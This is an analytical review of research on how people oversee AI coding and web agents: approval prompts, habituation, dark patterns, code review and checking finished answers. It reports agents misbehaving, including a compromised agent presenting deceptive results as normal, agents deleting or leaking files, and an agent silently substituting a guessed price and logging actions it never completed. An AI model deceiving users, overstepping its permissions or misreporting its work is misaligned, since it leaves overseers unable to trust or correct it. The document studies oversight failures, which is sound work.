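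Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

However, users chose their own mode. A developer about to change a production database has good reason to stay in manual mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for such work. If many users reason this way, manual sessions will have more serious accidents even when people and the classifier are equally good at stopping them.

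The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, which Anthropic does not report. If the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, then at the published rates 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. It is equally possible that the systems flagged a smaller share of auto mode sessions than of manual ones, which would make auto mode's advantage larger than it appears.

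Anthropic also does not mention checking the model's grades against human judgement. The classifier is a language model too, and if the grader misses the same harms, auto mode sessions would look safer than they were.

The figures also don't show how many harmful actions people approved. In manual mode, some harmful actions may have run under a saved rule, without any prompt. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it would be weak evidence on its own because users chose which mode to use.

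### When the agent deceives the user

Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command, but people have less information when someone has tampered with an agent and it presents the results as normal. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people from Prolific, most of whom used AI tools often.

Each participant did three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate from a set of CVs, replying to emails, and comparing ways to travel. In the travel task, the agent overstated one company's price. After the tasks, the researchers asked neutrally whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

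Participants also saw one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a small reminder with every response, or an alert they had to acknowledge, which interrupted them when the output was suspicious. They noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the opening notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Only 2.7% correctly described what was wrong, though this figure appears to refer to the group with the opening notice.

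The sizes of the three groups are unclear. Li and colleagues write that they assigned 101, 103 and 99 people at random, but their tables give 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate in the tables, 14.1%, matches only the second set of numbers. If the groups were that uneven, the assignment may not have gone as described, and the differences between the warnings could partly reflect differences between the people who saw them. Whichever group sizes are right, the rate of noticing was low, because people missed three quarters of the cases even with the interrupting alert.

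The alert helped most where people could check the output easily. The rate of noticing rose from 6% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 10% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 8% to 15% in the travel task and from 9% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues think checking an itinerary or an email takes more effort than an interrupted person is willing or able to make.

Knowing that a task was risky did little to help participants notice deception. They rated errors in a medical report as the most serious, at 4.3 out of 5, but noticed the deception in only 7.3% of those cases. People who were confident that they could spot problems with AI did no better than people who were not.

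Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts are more easily deceived. With the opening notice, experts noticed something in 6.8% of cases and other participants in 9.6%. Experts noticed less often under all three warnings, but the gap is small, and the researchers report no significance test for it. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise did not visibly protect participants.

Many participants who missed the deception said afterwards that they trusted the agent more, particularly those who had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning can apparently reassure people that someone is keeping watch, even when they miss what it was meant to point out.

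These are rates of noticing, so they can't be compared directly with the refusals in Anthropic's study. Participants answered one question after finishing all three tasks and may have forgotten a passing doubt. On the other hand, counting "unsure" as noticing is generous. Every task involved a deceptive agent, so we don't know how many people would have said "yes" or "unsure" after working with an honest one. If 5% would have, almost nobody in the opening notice group noticed the deception.

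### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

A web page can also mislead an agent that nobody has tampered with. Dark patterns are page designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 shopping, social media and video pages, each with a different dark pattern, and compared people working alone with people overseeing an agent.

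Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, doing the other eight. They did not know the study was about dark patterns. They could pause the video at any time. Letting it run counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw the agent, averaged over the 16 pages. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person can change a task's rate by nine percentage points.

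Much of this success was due to Operator, which avoided the manipulation on 11 of the 16 pages without human help in an earlier phase of the study. On the other five, it stopped and asked the user for confirmation. Those five pages are a better test of the users, because Operator left the decision to them.

| What the page did | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
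| Selected a harmful setting in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Asked for consent in confusing words | 45% | 82% |
| Pressed for communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised relevant information | 20% | 33% |
| Made optional registration look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average | 33% | 54% |

Even with an agent cautious enough to stop in the right places, people avoided the manipulation on these pages only about half the time. When the agent explicitly asked about an action, participants nearly always examined it and then confirmed it. For example, many thought it was normal to register on a website, so they saw no reason to object to a request to create an account.

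The higher rates under oversight do not mean that people recognized more of the designs as manipulative. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered "no" after 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. The difference is about a dozen answers and could be chance.

Participants often avoided a manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Tang and colleagues counted this as success. All 16 pages were manipulative, so the study cannot show how often people would stop an agent on an honest page.

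Several participants looked only at what the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

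## Does attention fall as approvals accumulate?

Within a single session, people seem less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they answer more prompts. In Anthropic's tester study, about 17% of people refused the planted dangerous command when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The evidence from months of use is harder to interpret, because experienced users switch off more prompts but also interrupt the agent more often.

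### Why refusals fell during a session

Anthropic does not define "early" or give the size of the groups, but the overall refusal rate of 13.6% limits how large the late group could be. If every tester belonged to either the early or the late group, about 28% of them, or 300 people, saw the command late, and about 15 of those refused it. If some testers fell in between, the late group would be smaller. The drop is much too large to be chance if the late group had 300 people, but if it had only 20, the late rate would be based on a single refusal.

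One possible explanation is habituation, a weaker response to a prompt because the person has seen it many times. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects*, a study of screen design, excludes tired senses and muscles from its definition, so a person can be habituated to a prompt without being tired. Another possible explanation is fatigue, because testers may have read everything less carefully after a long stretch of coding, including the prompts.

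Testers may also have concluded that the prompts were safe, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. That could explain why they didn't read it, but it would hardly justify approving a clearly dangerous command after reading it.

It is also possible that nobody's attention changed and the late group contained different people. Suppose a fifth of the testers who saw an early command were quick clickers who refuse 5% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, while the rest refuse 20%. The early refusal rate would then be 17%. If only quick clickers got through 50 prompts before their session ended, the late rate would be 5%. Some testers may also have reached the late group because their tasks produced more prompts or because they let the agent do more.

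Random placement of the planted command would settle this part of the question, but Anthropic writes only that the command came "partway" through each session. If its position had been random for each tester, researchers could compare testers who met the command early with those who met it late, among sessions that ran past 50 prompts. The two groups would contain the same kinds of people. The comparison has to leave out shorter sessions because a tester who stops after 30 prompts never sees a command placed at prompt 60.

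Random placement alone wouldn't separate habituation from fatigue, because the number of prompts and the time spent working increase together. Researchers would also have to vary the number of prompts within the same amount of time, or give some testers a break.

Whatever caused the decline, it accounts for few of the dangerous commands that testers approved, because most testers approved the command even near the start. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved about 874.

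The speed of the decline matters when deciding how often an agent should ask for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared several prompting policies in 21,840 simulated trials. The ranking of the policies depended on an assumption about how much each prompt in a ten-task session increases the chance that the next one gets approved. Anthropic's two percentages are not enough data to replace that assumption with a measured curve.

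### Security warnings over days and weeks

Computer users ignored repeated warnings before AI agents existed. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied this habit with brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment. Attention to the warnings fell over a working week, and users became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings during the three-week field experiment.

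Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes researchers who report that attention partly recovered from one day to the next when people saw no warnings in between, but not enough to offset the decline across the week. If permission prompts work the same way, a developer who answers them every day will start each day a little less attentive than the day before.

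Vance and colleagues also tested a warning that changed its appearance each time. It held people's attention much better, even with only four versions, and users still mostly heeded it after three weeks. A new colour or layout would do little for someone who was tired, so this suggests that much of the decline was habituation.

In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, a companion paper on the five-day experiment, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded that single-session studies are a valid stand-in for longer ones. That makes Anthropic's within-session result more interesting, provided that it reflects a change in the same people. People may get used to permission prompts even faster than to security warnings, because most prompts concern routine work, whereas a warning at least suggests that something is wrong.

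### What practitioners say about their own attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

One interviewee described habituation. They had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another still read and answered each request, but found it "exhausting". Two others blamed deadlines. One of them, with three hours left to deliver, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Time pressure can make someone skip even the first prompt of the day, so a break or a new design might not help.

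Three interviewees paid less attention, with good reason, when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage the agent can do. One interviewee became more careful over time after reading "horror stories" about agents.

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. If they do, getting used to harmless prompts would matter less. However, people have to notice that a request is dangerous before they can check it more carefully, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a command whose danger was supposed to be obvious.

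These findings are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably an underestimate. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions may also be overrepresented. In a screening survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the answers suggest a problem that counting refusals would miss.

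### How many prompts users have switched off

In a 2026 post on building auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In a later post, that August, it reported 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

The increase could also come from a better agent that proposes fewer bad actions, or from a change in who uses the product. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted prompts the same way both times. When users set standing rules that stop the prompts for harmless commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier, and the approval rate should fall. It rose, but without knowing how the other factors changed, we can't say how much of the rise is due to inattention.

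The settings that users chose are more informative about how often they face a decision at all. Anthropic's August post gives these figures, with the first three rows describing June 2026:

| Setting | Share |
|---|---|
| Manually created an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allow any shell command | 5% |
| Allow any command for an interpreter such as Python | 43% |
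| Have bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Start with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

A user who allows every Python command probably wants to avoid a prompt each time the agent runs a script. But Python runs whatever code it receives, so the rule permits almost anything, including deleting files or sending data over the internet. Anthropic treats blanket rules for interpreters like Python as practically equivalent to allowing every shell command.

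It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of the 49.5% with a rule. In the first case, almost half of active users have a rule that permits nearly everything, compared with about a quarter in the second. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Users who stop reading prompts can start again later. But if they have allowed every Python command, they won't see prompts for those commands unless they remove the rule or switch modes. Auto mode suspends rules this broad and restores them when the user leaves it.

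Switching off prompts can also be sensible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic does not report how many of the bypassed sessions ran on disposable machines rather than personal computers. The 62% also includes people who clicked "don't ask again" just once.

### Approving less and interrupting more

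People can supervise an agent without approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted.

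One reading is that users get used to an agent that usually behaves well, stop checking, and step in only when a problem becomes hard to ignore. Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the work. New users can refuse an action at the approval prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. With auto-approval on, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent.

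For the same reason, interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose that new users auto-approve 20% of their turns and experienced users 40%. If everybody interrupted 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others, the overall interruption rate would be 5% for new users and 9% for experienced users. Anthropic doesn't publish separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session, so we can't check whether experienced users interrupt auto-approved work more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, concluding from the same numbers that experienced users grant more freedom but don't step in much more often.

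The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These users may have preferred auto-approval from their first week, while more cautious users stopped using the agent or used it less. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action.

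The reasons for interrupting fit both readings. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed what they were asking for (5%). A correction suggests that the user was following the work. A user who stopped a stuck agent was probably near the screen but might not have checked any of its actions. The common reasons listed don't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

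The study also has some evidence that watching gets harder as the work grows. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch easily, but by early January the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both percentages are upper estimates because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

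Among Anthropic employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Success on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the employees may have had less to correct.

A planted-error study could test whether experienced users have lost vigilance or switched to monitoring. Researchers could show each user a fake dangerous action during auto-approved work in the tenth session, and a different one in the five-hundredth, and record whether the user stops each in time. Users should stop fewer of these actions as they gain experience if they are losing vigilance, and at least as many if they have become good monitors. Eye tracking, or a record of whether the agent's window was in the foreground, would also help distinguish users who watch and find nothing wrong from those who aren't watching.

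### The same reviewers over seven months

Research on code review comes closer to following individual people. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone usually reviews before it is added. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together, they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months.

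Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most other reviews were comments without a verdict. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the late period, 28% approved less often, and 20% did not change.

In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get noticeably smaller either. A statistical model linked the increase to the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all to the date. This is some evidence that better code from the agents was not the cause, because an update to an agent should affect new and experienced reviewers alike. But each person's experience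 grows as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are difficult to separate.

The researchers did not measure code quality, so they cannot rule out that reviewers were right to approve more. They favour habituation because people also wrote fewer inline comments, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers who became more approving tended to cut their comments the most. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so both habituation and improved code would produce more approvals and fewer comments.

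The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This doesn't establish whether attention fell either, because the requests may have spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of people reviewing AI code, found that approvals rose steadily. The researchers had also expected the language of the reviews to deteriorate, but it did not.

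### When nobody stops the damage

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have. Most came from GitHub, and others from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

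Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, so six reports must fall into both groups. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its output.

The 80 reports show that serious accidents happen with automatic approval, but not that they happen more often than with manual approval. Comparing the two would require knowing how many sessions used each kind of approval across the 13 products in the collection. Public reports also skew towards dramatic events, because people are more likely to post about a deleted home directory than about a prompt they read and refused.

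More attention might not have helped in the cases with uninformative prompts. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. Another user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code and included an option to skip future prompts for the editing command in that line. A careful reader could understand the replacement and still not know which files later uses of that command would change.

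Some users removed a safeguard for one task and then left it off. One person using the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Monitoring also has a limit, because some harm can't be undone. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately. In the reports where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. Only 0.8% of the actions on Anthropic's public API appeared to be irreversible, so a user who watches and interrupts can usually still correct a mistake. But the user has to stop an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

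## Can people tell whether an agent's finished work is correct?

In a small controlled study, people whose sole task was to judge an agent's finished answers recognised only about half of the wrong ones. A display designed to make checking easier did not raise that share, and it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

The study is the last of three that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues describe in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study used Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. Many expected to do most of their checking at the end, because they wanted to do something else while the agent ran.

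### Half of the finished tasks were wrong

In the first study, participants supervised the pizza, tuna recipe and aquarium tasks live and at the same time. These are almost certainly the sessions that Mozannar and colleagues describe, since both papers quote the same remarks from participants.

| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 8 | – | 1 | 5 |
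| Tuna recipes | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 2 | – | 10 | 1 |

Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. There are more attempts than participants because the researchers counted some tasks twice when a participant changed the goal. The counts describe what the participant and the agent achieved together, so they don't show how often participants noticed mistakes. A result still counted as wrong if the participant noticed a mistake but couldn't get the agent to fix it.

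In the wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, since it was wrong. In the recipe task, the agent usually did not scroll down to the site's appetiser section, although the heading was visible.

Participants still liked the interface, which scored about 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Three quarters of them found it easy to use. Such ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether an interface helps people notice a wrong result.

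### How a guessed ticket price went unnoticed

In the aquarium task, the agent has to work out what annual passes would save two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who plan to visit four times a year. The Seattle Aquarium admits children aged 3 and under free, so the family needs two adult tickets and one child ticket per visit. The family pass in Seattle Aquarium's *Membership Benefits* (2023) covers two adults and up to six children. The saving is therefore

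saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − family pass.

In six runs, the agent could not find the child price, so it estimated one and used the estimate in its calculation. Only three participants noticed. An estimate five dollars too low made the saving twenty dollars too low, which still looked plausible. To notice the error, a participant had to find the step where the agent had failed to find the price. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans they would have had to search were wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

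Participants were unlikely to find that step because of how they checked the work. Four looked mainly at the final result, and four others investigated only when something in the output seemed wrong. Neither habit is likely to catch a wrong number that looks normal. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Even the three who noticed the guess did not get the right answer. A person who spots a mistake still has to find the correct information or get the agent to find it.

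The question was also ambiguous. The Seattle Aquarium charges different prices on different days, so a "daily ticket" has no single price. Three participants noticed this. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. The aquarium also has a separate price for Washington residents. The family would buy 12 tickets a year, so a resident discount of one dollar per ticket would change the correct answer by 12 dollars.

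Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. One learned of it because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Ten of the 12 results were wrong, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else.

### Three ways to summarise the work

The researchers next tested whether people would find more errors with a shorter summary than with a long trace. Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the live sessions, judged nine finished tasks, three with each of three displays. Two of the three answers shown with each display were wrong.

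The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification, with links to highlighted screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one completed. Below them, it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership did not need to cover guests. The researchers made all the displays by hand from real runs with GPT-4o, and participants could also open the original trace.

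The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers misjudged | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification display, but each display was tested on different tasks, and some wrong answers were probably easier to doubt than others. One wrong answer shown with the specification claimed that no gym near a park in Manhattan offered classes before 7 am. One shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong files for the dog genome, which few people could recognise from memory.

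The scoring was also uneven. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted this as correct on both tasks where the citation display showed a wrong answer, but on only one of the two such tasks for each of the other displays. The best and worst displays differed by only six answers, so the ranking is a reason to test the specification further rather than evidence that it works.

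People also spent longer with the specification. They turned to the original trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citation display. They may have caught more errors with the specification because its list of requirements was useful, or because the list was hard to follow on its own and they went back to the trace.

Checking was slow with every display. Participants had estimated that doing such a task themselves would take seven to eight minutes on average, and they spent about that long checking the agent's answer. The checking times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so an ordinary check would be quicker. Still, an agent saves little work if the user has to check every answer this thoroughly.

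### Why reasonable steps were misleading

Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer because, they said, the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." They treated the process as evidence that the answer was correct, although they had the answer itself to check. Participants in He and colleagues' study may have made the same mistake before execution, when they trusted flawed but well-structured plans, but they did not yet have a result to check.

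An agent can follow a sensible method and still copy the wrong number or overlook an entry. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, that all the right answers come from reasonable-looking steps, and that nine in ten of the wrong ones do too. Someone who sees reasonable-looking steps should then put the chance of a right answer at

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%,

compared with 50% before looking. In the same example, steps that look unreasonable would be conclusive, because only wrong answers have them.

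Looking at the process helped some participants find errors. In one task, the agent had to name hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. The process is therefore worth reading to find missing or mistaken steps, but it is weak evidence that the agent did the other steps correctly.

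Participants caught errors least often with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on process. This fits this explanation, though the unbalanced tasks could also account for it. Four participants gave the presence of evidence as a reason for accepting a wrong answer. Some did not open all the screenshots attached to a claim, and several believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

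The displays could also repeat the agent's mistakes. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers ticked it as met, because a summary generated from the trace would probably do the same. A reader who relied on the tick would then miss an error that the original page might have revealed.

Some errors were hard to see because the agent had left something out. It failed to find a film with the actress Isabelle Adjani that met a set of criteria, although one existed. Asked which of Apple's directors had not held top executive positions elsewhere when they joined the board, it named one person instead of three. Participants could use the trace to check the pages the agent had visited, but they would have had to go through the board themselves to find the missing directors. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

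### The same catch rate with a better display

For the controlled study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots.

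Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, which now ran on GPT-5. They saw four answers in a copy of the usual interface and four in the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely. They had to say yes or no to whether each answer was correct, then rate their confidence from 1 to 7.

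With the new display, overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not state what share of the wrong answers people caught, but it can be worked out from their results. People using the new display accepted all 24 right answers, so their other 13 correct judgements (37 − 24) must have come from recognising 13 of the 24 wrong answers.

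With the usual display, people's confidence ratings for the right answers they rejected averaged 1.50, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Those values fit exactly two ratings, a 1 and a 2. People therefore accepted 22 right answers and again recognised 13 wrong ones (35 − 22). The average confidence ratings for the other answers fit the same counts.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
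| Wrong answers recognised (catch rate) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Confidence when recognising a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would matter most with an agent that is usually right, because false alarms happen only on correct answers.

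People caught the same share of wrong answers with both displays, but one display could still be better. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the true difference could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction, so the study rules out a dramatic improvement but not a smaller, useful one.

### More confidence in wrong answers

When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 with the usual display to 4.82 with the new one. On the researchers' scale, 3 means "somewhat confident", 4 "moderately confident" and 5 "quite confident".

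With the usual display, people were clearly less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, and this doubt could have led them to check an answer again before relying on it. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both. The study ended with the rating, so it cannot show whether the extra confidence would have led anyone to act on a wrong answer.

The researchers measured such differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction because averages from few people are unreliable. For the wrongly accepted answers, the difference is 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.35, which gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By the convention the researchers used, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

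| Effect of the new display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Most of the intervals run from a sizeable effect in one direction to a sizeable effect in the other, so the data are reasonably compatible with either. The researchers conclude that their display helped people find errors faster, but the interval for that effect includes zero. The interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero, and its calculation treats the 22 wrongly accepted answers as if they came from 22 different people. There were only 12 participants, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

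*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a later paper on the summaries that agents write, describes the new display as improving users' confidence more than their accuracy. Higher confidence doesn't help a person who has accepted a wrong answer.

Added explanations do not always raise people's confidence. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received advice from an AI system. Their average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether they saw no explanation or one of two kinds. These participants did not review an agent's trace, so something particular to the new display may have raised confidence.

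The green ticks are one possible explanation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that incorrect ticks reassured people, and one participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". However, the researchers did not test the display without ticks. They also made the annotations by hand, and an automated version could introduce additional mistakes.

### When people can redo the task

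Many participants in the controlled study used the browser to do the task themselves. Someone who looks up the museum's ticket prices and calculates the saving will reach the same verdict whichever display they started from. If half of all judgements came from redoing the task, a display that raised the catch rate by 20 points among the rest would raise the overall rate by only 10 points. *ReTrace* (2025), a study of new ways to display a model's reasoning, had a similar problem. Its answers were easy to check, so accuracy was high with every display.

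To avoid this problem, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people questions they were unlikely to be able to solve. They recruited high school graduates on Prolific and showed them a model's answers to questions from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

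The shares of wrong answers rejected follow from the published accuracy figures:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

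Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their data support this better for one-sided arguments, because full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. People rejected noticeably more wrong answers only when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer, and that six-point gain could be chance in groups of this size.

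Even the best explanations brought overall accuracy to only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants did considerably better with either display, probably in part because they could look things up. Preventing people from looking things up makes it easier to see what an explanation contributes, but leaves them with little else to base their judgment on.

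Outside a study, people could redo the task but often wouldn't bother. Several participants in the controlled study said they would want a much lighter check in everyday life, and one said they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. Even in the study, nine of the 12 concentrated on parts where mistakes would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and they often missed an error elsewhere. The catch rate in routine use may therefore be lower than 54%.

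The participants' technical background may also have helped them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people could change their first answer after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Those with experience of AI switched from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion 32% of the time, compared with 40% for those without. They were also slightly less willing to accept a correct suggestion when their own answer was wrong, so they may have been more sceptical of suggestions in general rather than better at judging them.

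### When "good enough" counts as correct

Some people accept results they know are imperfect. Three participants in the live sessions saw no need to correct minor inaccuracies, including one who was content with five of the six tuna recipes. The researchers classed that result as acceptable, but a stricter grader would have called it wrong.

Five other participants revised their goal after seeing some or all of the result, for example by ordering more food once they had seen the menu. Another ran into technical trouble on a restaurant's website and asked for a table comparing several vendors instead. A result could satisfy the original request but not the new one, so the researchers graded it against each separately.

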